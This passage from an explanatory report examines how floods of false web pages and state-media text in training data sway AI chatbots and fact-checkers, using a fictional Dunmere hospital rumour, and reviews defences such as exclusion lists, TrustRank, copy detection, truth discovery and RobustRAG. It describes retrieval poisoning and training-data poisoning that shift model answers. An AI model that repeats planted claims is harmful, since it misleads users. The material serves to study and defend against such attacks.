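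Searching the web can reduce belief in misinformation. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found in trials with 2,858 people that it did so about as much as talking to a chatbot. The trials covered political issues, on which reliable material is probably easier to find than on the latest false story.

### False claims in training data

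Search results can't explain every error, because a model also learns from its training data. The dates mostly rule out training on the Pravda network's own pages as an explanation for the errors in the 2025 audits. Common Crawl held hardly any of the network's English pages in November 2024, and the models tested by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues had probably finished most of their training by then. The models could still have learned the same claims from Russian state media, which Pravda copies.

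DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model trained on text up to December 2023, had memorised such material. Given the opening sentence of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

The same method failed with a website run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of archived pages is therefore a poor predictor of what a model learns. Developers filter their data and remove duplicates, and repeated copies of one article may affect a model more than thousands of different pages that a filter discards. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily endorse it when someone asks a question.

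Better evidence that training changes answers comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from an app that distributes approved content. They then searched CulturaX, a public training collection derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

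To test the effect, the researchers further trained three copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model whose training data included little Chinese text. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and the third on random Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared its answers with the original model's.

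After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answers were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

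The comparison with unscripted news controls for subject and language. Without it, the result might only show that Chinese writing about China is more favorable than English writing. But the experiment added the articles in one block at the end of training, to a model that knew little Chinese. A commercial developer mixes such articles with trillions of other words, so the same number of articles would probably have less effect.

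Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into a common language, and picked the one more favourable to the government. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75% of the time for questions about China and about half the time for other subjects.

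The researchers also studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the media were less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways. GPT-3.5 is very old, but the researchers report repeating three of their six studies, including this one, with models that were current in 2026.

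These results concern attitudes towards governments, whereas a fact-checker has to decide whether a specific event happened. The study did not test whether scripted news makes a model accept a false event. Training could still affect a fact-checker indirectly, because a model that has learned a government's view of a war may rate that government's latest claim as more plausible, even if the claim is too new to be in its training data.

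### State media in web archives

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media other training collections contain. They extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from the two large FineWeb collections, which are based on Common Crawl. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but separated government-controlled outlets from those with independent editors.

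In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use 2025 classifications for every year, which put Voice of America and its sister stations in the controlled group. With 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The share has risen sharply since late 2024 because publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages, which cut the number of independent pages to a fraction of its earlier level. The number of controlled pages changed relatively little, so flooding does not explain the sharp rise. News organisations that keep their work out of training data may be creating a data void in that data, even when anyone can read the articles online.

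All state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages, so the 93% is a large share of a small total. The proportion was much higher in some languages with little online text, at 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

In Chinese, the figure was only 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for matching text anywhere. Only 12% of those matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The two studies used different collections and definitions, so the close match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that most of the state's text reaches training data through copies on other sites. A developer who blocked only the official sites would miss those copies.

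Li and colleagues also tested what happens when models retrieve these articles. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. With retrieval, agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 tests, rose in 2 and stayed the same in 6. The models gave more consistent answers across languages when they could retrieve every claimant's media than when they could retrieve only one country's. The same articles can therefore influence a model through training or search, so finding them in a training archive doesn't show which one led to a particular answer.

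### An experiment to separate the causes

Each existing test covers part of the problem. Guerra and colleagues planted one page per claim and included almost no well-covered subjects. In *DRNOISE*, one direct true report greatly improved GPT-5.4's accuracy, so missing coverage can matter a lot, but every task had only one false document. A better experiment would vary the numbers of false and accurate pages independently for the same claims.

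Researchers could invent several hundred local events and run the test on a closed copy of the web, so that the public would not see the false pages. They would test each event with every combination of one, five or forty-five false pages and zero, one or twenty accurate pages, so that differences between subjects could not distort the result. Guerra and colleagues name those differences as the main obstacle to comparing voids with well-covered subjects. Some of the accurate pages should state the answer directly ("Dunmere hospital remains open"), and others only imply it.

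If errors rose steadily as the number of false pages increased from one to forty-five while the accurate pages stayed the same, volume would be a cause. If one false page caused nearly all the errors and a single direct denial corrected them, the main cause would be missing coverage. Both causes might also interact, with volume mattering only where accurate pages are scarce. The experiment would need to test forty-five pages from one publisher separately from forty-five pages from many publishers, because models react differently to them.

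A flood of false pages can cause errors by pushing accurate pages out of the search results, or by changing the answer even when the model receives accurate pages too. To tell which, the researchers would also skip the search and give the model a fixed set of eight pages, including one accurate page every time. If the errors disappeared, the flood must have caused them by keeping accurate pages out of the results.

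To test whether training data explains the errors, researchers would need two copies of an open model that differ only in whether their training data include the false articles, mixed in with ordinary text. They would then ask both copies about the invented events with search switched off. Any difference in the answers would have to come from training. For commercial models, outsiders can only approximate this test by comparing versions trained before and after a false story appeared, which will also differ in many other ways.

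Companies that run chatbots can record which pages a model retrieved before each answer. They could then check, without running an experiment, whether false answers usually follow a search that found many false pages, a search that found one false page and nothing else, or no search at all.

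## Defences that exclude, rate or add sources

A false page can't change a verdict if the checker never retrieves it. Some defences therefore try to keep false pages out of the search results, and others try to make sure there is an accurate page to find.

### Exclusion lists

An exclusion list names sites that a system must not retrieve or cite. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude Sonnet 5 during its audit of claims with almost no mainstream coverage. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way, in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other.

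A difference of three answers could easily be due to chance, and 34 answers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, Claude agreed with at least ten claims when it had almost no access to the listed sites. GDI licenses its own exclusion list, so it had no commercial reason to publish a disappointing result.

The claims probably reached Claude through other sites. Lawfare describes this happening with invented stories that Ukraine's president used stolen aid to buy a Cypriot casino hotel, a Tuscan villa and a superyacht. The stories first filled fringe outlets, then spread across the wider web, where chatbots found them. In the search study by Tonneau and colleagues, lists of known propaganda sites also missed most of the pages supporting pro-Kremlin narratives.

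A web address for a new site costs about ten dollars a year, but somebody has to find and investigate each site before adding it to a list, so the list is always out of date.

Suppose a list caught thirty of the forty-five false sites about Dunmere. The other fifteen would still outnumber the five accurate ones by three to one. A checker that drew eight pages at random would get at least one accurate page 95% of the time, up from 60% without the list, but on average six of the eight would still be false. The list would therefore help a checker that looks for contrary evidence much more than one that sides with the majority.

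Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that a list is working. GDI noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. If the list covered only that one, a blocked site could disappear from the links under an answer and still supply content for it.

### Source ratings

Ratings score publishers so that a system can prefer the better ones. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test in which the company used its ratings of 35,000 publishers to restrict a commercial model's sources. Whenever a question or answer matched a false claim in NewsGuard's database, the system also gave the model the company's debunk of that claim. On 30 prompts about Russian claims, the ten leading chatbots repeated the falsehood 20% of the time, while NewsGuard's version of the model never did.

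The debunks probably explain why this result looks far better than GDI's. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, said that the debunk was the only data the system had. A model given the answer with the question doesn't have to judge any sources. The test can't show what the ratings would have achieved alone, because NewsGuard always used them with the debunks. NewsGuard also compared its system with other companies' chatbots, not with the same model without the ratings and debunks. A system that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 prompts.

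The database would contain no debunk of the Dunmere story, so the result would depend on how the system treated unrated publishers. Accepting them would let in the forty-five new sites, while rejecting them might also exclude the hospital's own site and the local newspaper.

### Trust that spreads through links

Links offer a way to extend a few human judgements to millions of unrated sites. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, start from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person checks a small number of pages, called seeds, and trust then flows from the good seeds along their links. The formula is PageRank with one change:

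$$t(p)=d\sum_{u\to p}\frac{t(u)}{L(u)}+(1-d)\,s(p)$$

The new term, *s*(*p*), replaces the equal starting amount that PageRank gives every page. It divides the starting trust equally among the good seeds and gives every other page zero. As before, *d* is 0.85.

The paper illustrates web links with a diagram of four pages, which could be accurate pages about Dunmere. A resident's new page links to the regional health service. The health service links to the hospital, and the hospital links back to the health service and to a newspaper report, which links to nothing. Suppose a person has checked only the health service, so it is the only seed and starts with a trust of 1.

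In the first round, the health service passes 0.85 to the hospital and receives 0.15 as the seed. In the second, the hospital splits its 0.85 equally between its two links, and each half is multiplied by *d*. The newspaper therefore gets 0.36, and the health service gets 0.36 plus its 0.15, or 0.51. The hospital falls to 0.13. The scores settle after about twenty rounds.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank |
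|---|---|---|
| Resident's new page | 0.04 | 0 |
| Regional health service (seed) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Hospital | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Newspaper report | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The forty-five false pages have zero trust if only other false pages link to them. Another thousand such pages would also have zero trust, so TrustRank is a much better defence against volume than PageRank.

The resident's page has zero trust too, although it is accurate. Gyöngyi and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied TrustRank to 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista, more than 13 million of which had no links from other sites. They didn't consider this critical, because such sites ranked low anyway. That is reasonable for spam, but in a data void a page that nobody links to may be the only accurate one.

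A mistaken link can give trust to false pages. If the newspaper report linked to one false page, even to criticise it, that page would receive 0.07, almost as much trust as the report itself. If that page and a second false one then linked only to each other, trust would circulate between them until they had 0.26 and 0.22, and the first would outrank the health service. Adding more false pages wouldn't increase the total of 0.48, which they would all have to share. Real newspaper pages have many links and pass much less trust through each, but the hundreds of respectable sites that link to the Pravda network could give it a good deal of trust.

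TrustRank worked well against spam on the real web of 2003. The researchers chose 178 seed sites, each controlled by an identifiable institution or company. One researcher then judged a separate sample of sites by hand, looking for attempts to trick search engines, not for false statements. When the sites were divided into twenty groups by score, the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, whereas almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. A reputable site can still publish errors, and TrustRank would raise them along with the rest of the site's content.

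The choice of seeds also matters. Wu, Goel and Davison point out in *Topical TrustRank* that the seeds may not cover every topic and that the method favours larger communities. They propose dividing the seeds by topic and calculating trust separately for each. For Dunmere, that would mean including local institutions among the seeds, and somebody would have to check them first.

Search engines still use links to judge a site's reputation. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* explains that Bing does this partly by looking at which other sites link to it, and that a well-known news site has a higher reputation than a brand-new blog. This is sensible on average, but a new local newspaper starts with the same disadvantage as a new propaganda site.

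### One publisher posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. John Douceur, who introduced the term in 2002, showed that a large open system can't realistically prevent this unless some authority vouches for participants' identities, and the web has no such authority. Forty-five web addresses would cost the Dunmere operator under $500, so the number of sites reporting a closure is almost no evidence of how many witnesses there were.

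Investigators can look for signs of common ownership. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention thousands of shop-like web addresses that all led to the same server, and VIGINUM noticed that the Pravda developer had registered sites minutes apart. But an operator who knows about these checks can use several hosting companies and register the sites over a year. A long history of links from trusted publishers is harder to fake, so TrustRank resists Sybil attacks better than any method that counts sites.

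C2PA, a signed-provenance standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets publishers attach a record to a file that can include who made the file, when, and how they edited it. The publisher's software computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the content hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signature matches the publisher's certificate.

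Signing helps against impersonation. The people who made the fake *Le Point* video couldn't have added the magazine's signature without stealing its key. But a missing signature proves little, because most genuine videos still don't have one and many platforms strip the record when a user uploads a file.

A valid signature also doesn't make a report true or independent. The Dunmere operator could sign all forty-five articles, under a different name for each site, and every signature would be valid. Signatures would limit this only if the companies that issue certificates checked for common ownership, and those checks would also burden small publishers and people who need to stay anonymous. A signed notice from the regional health service would be useful because there is already reason to trust the health service.

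### Filtering training data

Developers can also remove propaganda from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. The developers first removed sites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They describe excluding the sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

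Bergmanis and colleagues still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, much as Waight and colleagues found most copies of Chinese state news outside known government and news sites. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of them.

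The topic filter catches copies wherever they appear, but it can't distinguish propaganda from honest reporting on the same subject, so it would also remove an independent Russian journalist's article about the war. The model's benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation, so they don't show whether the filtering changed its answers about Ukraine. Because the filter removes much of the Russian text on the war, the model might depend more on text in other languages or on search results.

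Removing duplicates is a less contentious way to reduce the effect of volume. For most languages, Bergmanis and colleagues discarded a document if more than half its text was in paragraphs that largely repeated earlier ones, measured by shared five-word sequences. This test does not detect translated copies. One long medical text got into the training data three times in Estonian, twice more in collections of translated sentences, and again in other languages, and the finished model could partly reproduce it. The Pravda network's machine translations could also get through.

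DFRLab expects the problem to be worst for future open-weight models, whose developers are the most likely to use public web archives without careful filtering. But filtering can't help with a story as recent as the one about Dunmere.

### Publishing the missing page

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which criticises NewsGuard's Pravda audit, favours putting more trustworthy material online about neglected subjects. An unpublished study by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, supports this approach. It found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

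Fact-checks seem to help even when a model doesn't retrieve them. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports on 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications by known influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether the story was true in 16%. If a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked the story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the other stories. The models also tended to echo the wording of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests they had learned from those corrections.

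The 17-point gap may overstate the benefit of fact-checks, because the fabrications that got one weren't chosen at random. Fact-checkers pick stories that have spread widely, and newspapers probably covered the same stories. The echoed wording is better evidence that the fact-checks themselves mattered, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory. Even if fact-checks help, a new correction can't enter a model's memory until its developer trains the next version.

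Retrieval systems can use a fact-check immediately. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best system's score from 0.27 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. Reasoning added only 0.06 points on average, and web search gave mixed results.

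The summaries came from the same articles that supplied the correct ratings, so the models were mostly looking up the answer. The experiment shows how valuable an existing fact-check is if the system can find it, but not that curated evidence would help with a claim nobody has checked.

For Dunmere, the health service could fill the gap with a page headed "Dunmere hospital remains open". Stating the answer directly matters a lot, as GPT-5.4's results in *DRNOISE* showed, but the page must also be retrieved. BM25 would score a denial that repeats the rumour's words about the same as each of the forty-five false pages, so if only these forty-six pages competed for eight places, the denial would get one about 17% of the time. A ranker that also considered trust would probably put the health service first. Publishing an accurate page and rating its source therefore work much better together than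 either does alone.

The health service also has to know about the rumour. It can't publish a denial of every story somebody might invent, and a denial may introduce the story to people who had never heard it.

### Warnings on thinly covered searches

A search engine that detects a data void can warn the user. Google used to show a banner when it had little confidence in the overall quality of its results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested the banner with 1.4 million queries taken from social media posts that urged people to search for something. The banner appeared for 301 of the queries (about 0.02%) in October 2023, for even fewer in March 2024, and for none in September 2024.

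Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google dropped the banner, since search results didn't improve enough to explain its disappearance. The average quality score of the sites Google returned rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over the year, and many queries that used to trigger the banner still led to unreliable sites. Using a model trained to recognise the kinds of search that had triggered the banner, they found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked. A simpler test based on site quality gave a similar number.

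The banner was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated their searches every few hours, about 3% of the queries that had the banner lost it by the next round. It never appeared on searches restricted to a single site, even when that site had the lowest possible quality score. Warnings could also hurt new local outlets, because research that the paper cites found that labelling a source's reputation as unknown may slightly reduce people's trust in accurate sources.

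Google can also withhold its AI summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes changes meant to stop summaries from appearing for searches that fall into data voids. About a year later, AI Overviews still repeated Thomas Germain's hot dog claim.

### Who decides which sources count

Anyone who keeps a list or sets a rating gains power over what other people read, and the targets of such lists often call them censorship. The Global Disinformation Index produces a Dynamic Exclusion List of news publications that it rates as high risk for disinformation. The organisation has been accused of political bias and has received some government funding, according to Wikiwand's *Global Disinformation Index*. In December 2025 the US State Department banned its chief executive, Clare Melford, from entering the country. The organisation reported in July 2026 that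 a federal court had since stayed the policy behind the ban.

Melford responded to the ban by saying that giving advertisers a choice is free-market capitalism, not censorship. This defence is reasonable for a list that companies consult when deciding where to advertise, but much weaker when a chatbot uses the list, because the person asking the question didn't choose the list and can't see which pages are missing.

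A better reply is that no system can avoid choosing between sources. A ranker that ignores reputation favours whoever publishes the most pages or words them best, which in Dunmere is the operator of the false sites. Users still have good reason to ask who made the choice and whether a publisher can challenge it.

GDI's test used a list for state operations, and outsiders can check evidence that a government runs a site. It is harder to agree on which news organisations are unreliable, as the dispute over counting Al Jazeera as state-aligned media shows. Reliability ratings also don't guarantee political balance. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the chatbots' cited sources as generally credible, yet the mix leaned left. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the search systems or the available reporting caused this.

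Lowering a site's rank does less harm than removing it if the rating is wrong. A chatbot could also tell the user when it has excluded pages and whose list it used. Both steps make mistakes easier to notice, though they don't settle who should rate the sources.

### What the companies say they do

Google's spam policies forbid publishing many unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Examples include copying feeds and translating them automatically, as the Pravda network does, and creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. In May 2026 Google clarified that the policies also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this added no new rules, and that Google has often taken months or years after announcing a policy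 to enforce it automatically.

A little evidence suggests that such filtering works. Claude cited the Pravda network on one question in FDD's audit, but Google's top results for that question left the network out. A chatbot that uses a different search service, or filters less strictly, doesn't get that protection.

Microsoft lists credibility second, after relevance, among the factors Bing uses to rank pages. Bing considers whether a site does its own reporting and whether it credits the sources it copies. It removes or demotes sites only in limited cases, such as illegal content, and may show warnings about harmful or misleading material. The warnings described in Bing's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World* concern dangers such as self-harm and child abuse, not news that few sources have covered.

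The AI companies gave NPR more general answers. OpenAI pointed to the published rules for its models, which call for evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said that Claude should note when claims are disputed or sources conflict, and Meta said that it filters its training data. OpenAI also acts against people who use its models to produce propaganda. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The account owners could switch to an open-weight model, where nobody can cut off their access.

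None of these statements gives a figure for how many planted pages still get through. Google acknowledged the underlying weakness in its 2025 description of AI Mode, its conversational search, warning that if the vast majority of online information about a topic takes one view, the answer may reflect that imbalance.

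## Defences that change how evidence is weighed

Suppose the exclusion lists and ratings have missed the false sites, and a checker has retrieved eight pages about Dunmere. Seven report that the hospital closed, and the eighth is the list of visiting hours. A majority vote would return the wrong verdict. Several defences change how much each page counts to avoid this error, but most work well only while false pages are a minority of those retrieved.

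### Detecting copies through shared mistakes

Two students who both answer an exam question correctly may each have known the answer, but if they make the same odd mistake, one probably copied from the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) used this idea in *Integrating Conflicting Data* to detect copying between websites. Their example compares sources that list where five computer scientists work. The table shows three of these sources, of which A is right throughout and C copied from B.

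| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | MIT | MIT |
| Dewitt | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | Irvine | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote among these three would get Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

To judge whether two sources are linked, the method compares how probable their answers would be with and without copying. In their main test, Dong and colleagues assumed that a source working alone is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer with a probability of only 0.0004 (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100), compared with about 0.16 if one copies from the other. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by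 about 400. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement multiplies them by 0.2:

$$\text{odds of copying}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times 1.2^{\,k_t}\times 400^{\,k_f}\times 0.2^{\,k_d}$$

*α* is the probability of copying before anyone compares the answers, and *k*<sub>t</sub>, *k*<sub>f</sub> and *k*<sub>d</sub> are the numbers of shared true answers, shared false answers and differing answers. If *α* is 20%, the starting odds of copying are 1 to 4. B and C share two right answers and three wrong ones, which raises the odds to about 23 million to 1. A and B share two right answers and differ on three, so the probability of copying falls to about 0.3%.

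The method still gives a copier some weight, because the copier may have checked some answers or added its own. A source that certainly copies from one earlier source counts as 0.2 of a vote, and one linked to two earlier sources counts as 0.04. An original and its copies together count for at most 1.25 votes, however many copies there are. All forty-five Dunmere pages together would therefore count as 1.25 votes, if the program recognised them as copies.

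This removes most of the advantage of volume, but the wrong answers still win, because each gets 1.2 votes from B and C together while each right answer gets only one vote, from A. In the full example, a fourth source agrees with A about Dewitt and Halevy, which is enough to correct those two answers.

The program also has to work out which answers are mistakes. It starts with a rough estimate of who copied whom, takes a vote, uses the winning answers to improve the estimate, and votes again. In the first round, it put the probability of a link between A and the fourth source at 87%, only because they agreed on three answers. Once the vote had identified those answers as right, the probability fell to 18%.

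Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed author names for 1,263 computer-science books, often incorrectly. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71% of them, and allowing for copying raised this to 83%. A vote among the ten or so most-copied bookstores was right for only 58%, so other sites often copy unreliable sources.

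Copying is harder to detect in news than in book listings. Two bookstores may have hundreds of books in common, but two new sites about Dunmere may share only one story. Whether that story is evidence of copying depends on whether it is false, which is what the checker is trying to find out. "Did the hospital close?" also has only one wrong answer, so under the formula a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4, not 400. Shared invented details, such as the same quotation from a nurse, would be much better evidence.

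*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method becomes ineffective when sites copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes. If twenty newspapers printed an accurate agency report, the checker would count them as twenty independent sources and be overconfident in the story, although the story would be true.

In a simulation, Dong and colleagues added sites that all gave the same false answer to 25 ordinary sources. A thousand sites that copied everything could not change the accepted answer to one question, but when half of each site's other content was its own, six sites were enough to change it. The method should therefore work better against the Pravda network, which mostly copies, than against publishers who mix copied stories with their own material.

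Checking for copies also takes time. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) turns the same reasoning into a running score for each pair of sources, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sources. The 877 bookstores make about 385,000 pairs, and a million websites would make half a trillion. A checker could limit the comparison to the sites it retrieved, but it would still need a record of what else each site had published.

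### Estimating reliability and truth together

No other source agrees with A about where Carey works, so copy detection alone can't correct that answer. The program also has to give more weight to sources that are usually right. Truth discovery methods do this without anyone rating the sources in advance. They start by giving every source equal weight and estimating which answers are true. They then score each source by how well its answers match those estimates, use the scores to weigh the answers again, and repeat.

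In the version that Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) set out in *Data Fusion*, a source's accuracy *A* is the average probability that its answers are true, and its vote has the weight

$$\log\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. The program multiplies this weight by the fraction of a vote that remains after the discount for copying. In the earlier example, Source A's estimated accuracy rose from 52% after the first round to 97% in the eleventh, while B's fell from 53% to 40%. From the fourth round, the program had all five researchers right. On the bookstore data, combining reliability with copy detection raised precision from 83% to 87%, but the running time grew from 28 seconds to 186. A majority vote took 0.2 seconds.

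The same loop can help a flood if the program doesn't detect the copying. Suppose the program has no data on the Dunmere sites except the eight retrieved pages, and starts by rating each site 80% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, each page then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Seven pages against one make the odds 4,096 to 1 that the hospital closed. The program then raises the accuracy of the seven false sites to 99.98% and lowers the hospital's to 0.02%. In the next round, each false page multiplies the odds of closure by 4,096, and the hospital's own page also counts as evidence for the closure, because the program now rates the hospital's site as almost always wrong.

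If the program recognised the copies from the start, the seven pages would count as 1.25 votes, and the probability that the hospital had closed would be about 59%. One more independent page showing that the hospital was open would make the probability that it was still open 74%.

Methods that estimate sources' reliability without checking for copying can be less accurate than a simple majority vote. This happened in one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, where 80% of the sources were copiers. On the bookstore data, these methods did better than the vote, 79% against 71% in one case, so the harm depends on who copies whom. A source's good record also doesn't guarantee that a given answer is true. In the simulation of false sites, four sites that were otherwise accurate could get one false answer accepted, although changing five answers took more than 700 sites.

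*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies this approach to language models. The system groups documents by source, collects an answer from each source, and gives more reliable sources more weight in the vote. With equal weights, it becomes a majority vote. The paper leaves the definition of a source to whoever builds the system. That choice matters a lot in a flood because, if every web address counts as a source, the Dunmere operator has forty-five sources, none with a record that would justify a low weight.

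### Answering from each page separately

When a language model receives all the pages in one prompt, a single false page can change how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, RobustRAG, that prevents this. The model answers the question from each page alone, or replies "I don't know", and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

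For multiple-choice questions it takes a vote. Suppose seven of ten pages support the right answer and three support a wrong one. If a false page replaces one of the seven, the vote is 6 to 4 and the right answer still wins. If false pages replace two, the vote is 5 to 5. More generally, *m* replaced pages can't change the winner as long as

$$\text{winner's votes}-\text{runner-up's votes}>2m$$

This guarantee holds whatever the false pages contain and however much their author knows about the system.

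Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. If all ten pages give an answer, a keyword must occur in at least two answers to be kept. The model then writes the final answer from the kept keywords without seeing the pages again. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word, and no page can add more than a fixed amount to the total.

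Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with small models that are now old, on 100 questions per dataset with ten Google results for each question. With one planted page, they could guarantee a right answer to 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions, but to only 26% to 38% of the short-answer questions. These are worst-case figures, and RobustRAG did better against actual false text. A planted page made an ordinary system give the intended wrong answer to 37% to 80% of the short-answer questions, and RobustRAG reduced this to 3% to 15%. RobustRAG reads the ten results separately, but each reading is short, so it took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

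The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that the problem is solvable only if useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones, and that this is realistic because a search engine will usually keep most planted pages out. But when He and colleagues added the largest amount of false evidence to AVeriTeC, it made up 61% to 83% of the results.

In Dunmere, the guarantee would protect the wrong answer. "Closed" leads by seven votes to one, so it would still win 5 to 3 if accurate pages replaced two of the false ones. The real margin might be wider, because a model given only the visiting hours may answer "I don't know." Reading pages separately also makes it difficult to answer questions that require several records, like those in *DRNOISE*. Putting pages in small groups helps, but then one false page can spoil a whole group.

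Newer designs have the same limit. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples several small sets of the retrieved texts and combines what the model produces from each. In the standard test, the researchers poisoned 20% of the retrieved texts, but the system retrieves only eight and they rounded down, so only one text was poisoned. *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes that most of the retrieved texts are honest, so it estimates their central meaning and uses it to decide which to trust. If seven of the eight falsely report a closure, the estimate will fall among the false texts, and the one giving the visiting hours will look like the outlier.

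### Training a model to ignore repetition

Another approach changes the model. Schuster and colleagues had found that showing a table twice could reverse a model's preference for a government source, so they trained Gemma-3-4B to resist this effect. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher. The trained copy was given prompts in which one table appeared twice and learned to give the answers the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A second, smaller part of the training kept the trained copy's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's.

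The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts, so the model could not have memorised how to treat each kind of source. The table shows averages over seven training runs.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the government source, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 to 9.55 points | 29.6 to 21.5 points |
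| Government against social media | 33.2 to 7.2 points | 3.4 to 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 78–79%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over an unnamed one, and its preference for government sources over social media grew. These results depended on both the training and a prompt telling the model to consider credibility.

The method adds no searches or extra readings after training. But the researchers tested it on only one small model, with short tables and a forced choice between two answers. They don't know whether it would work in more realistic settings, and they note that deleting the duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their tests. They didn't test the harder case of a flood of reworded articles.

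Training could also make a model less responsive to real agreement. After training, Gemma distinguished less between two accounts that each had their own table and two accounts that shared one. This is right if the second account copied the first, but wrong if it came from another witness.

### Discarding passages that look alike

A simpler defence removes similar passages before the model reads them. A filter tested by He and colleagues sorts each set of search results into two groups by meaning and discards the more tightly packed group as suspicious. They tried it on DEFAME and InFact, with false evidence equal to 1% of the pool. Some of this evidence was uniform and some was more varied.

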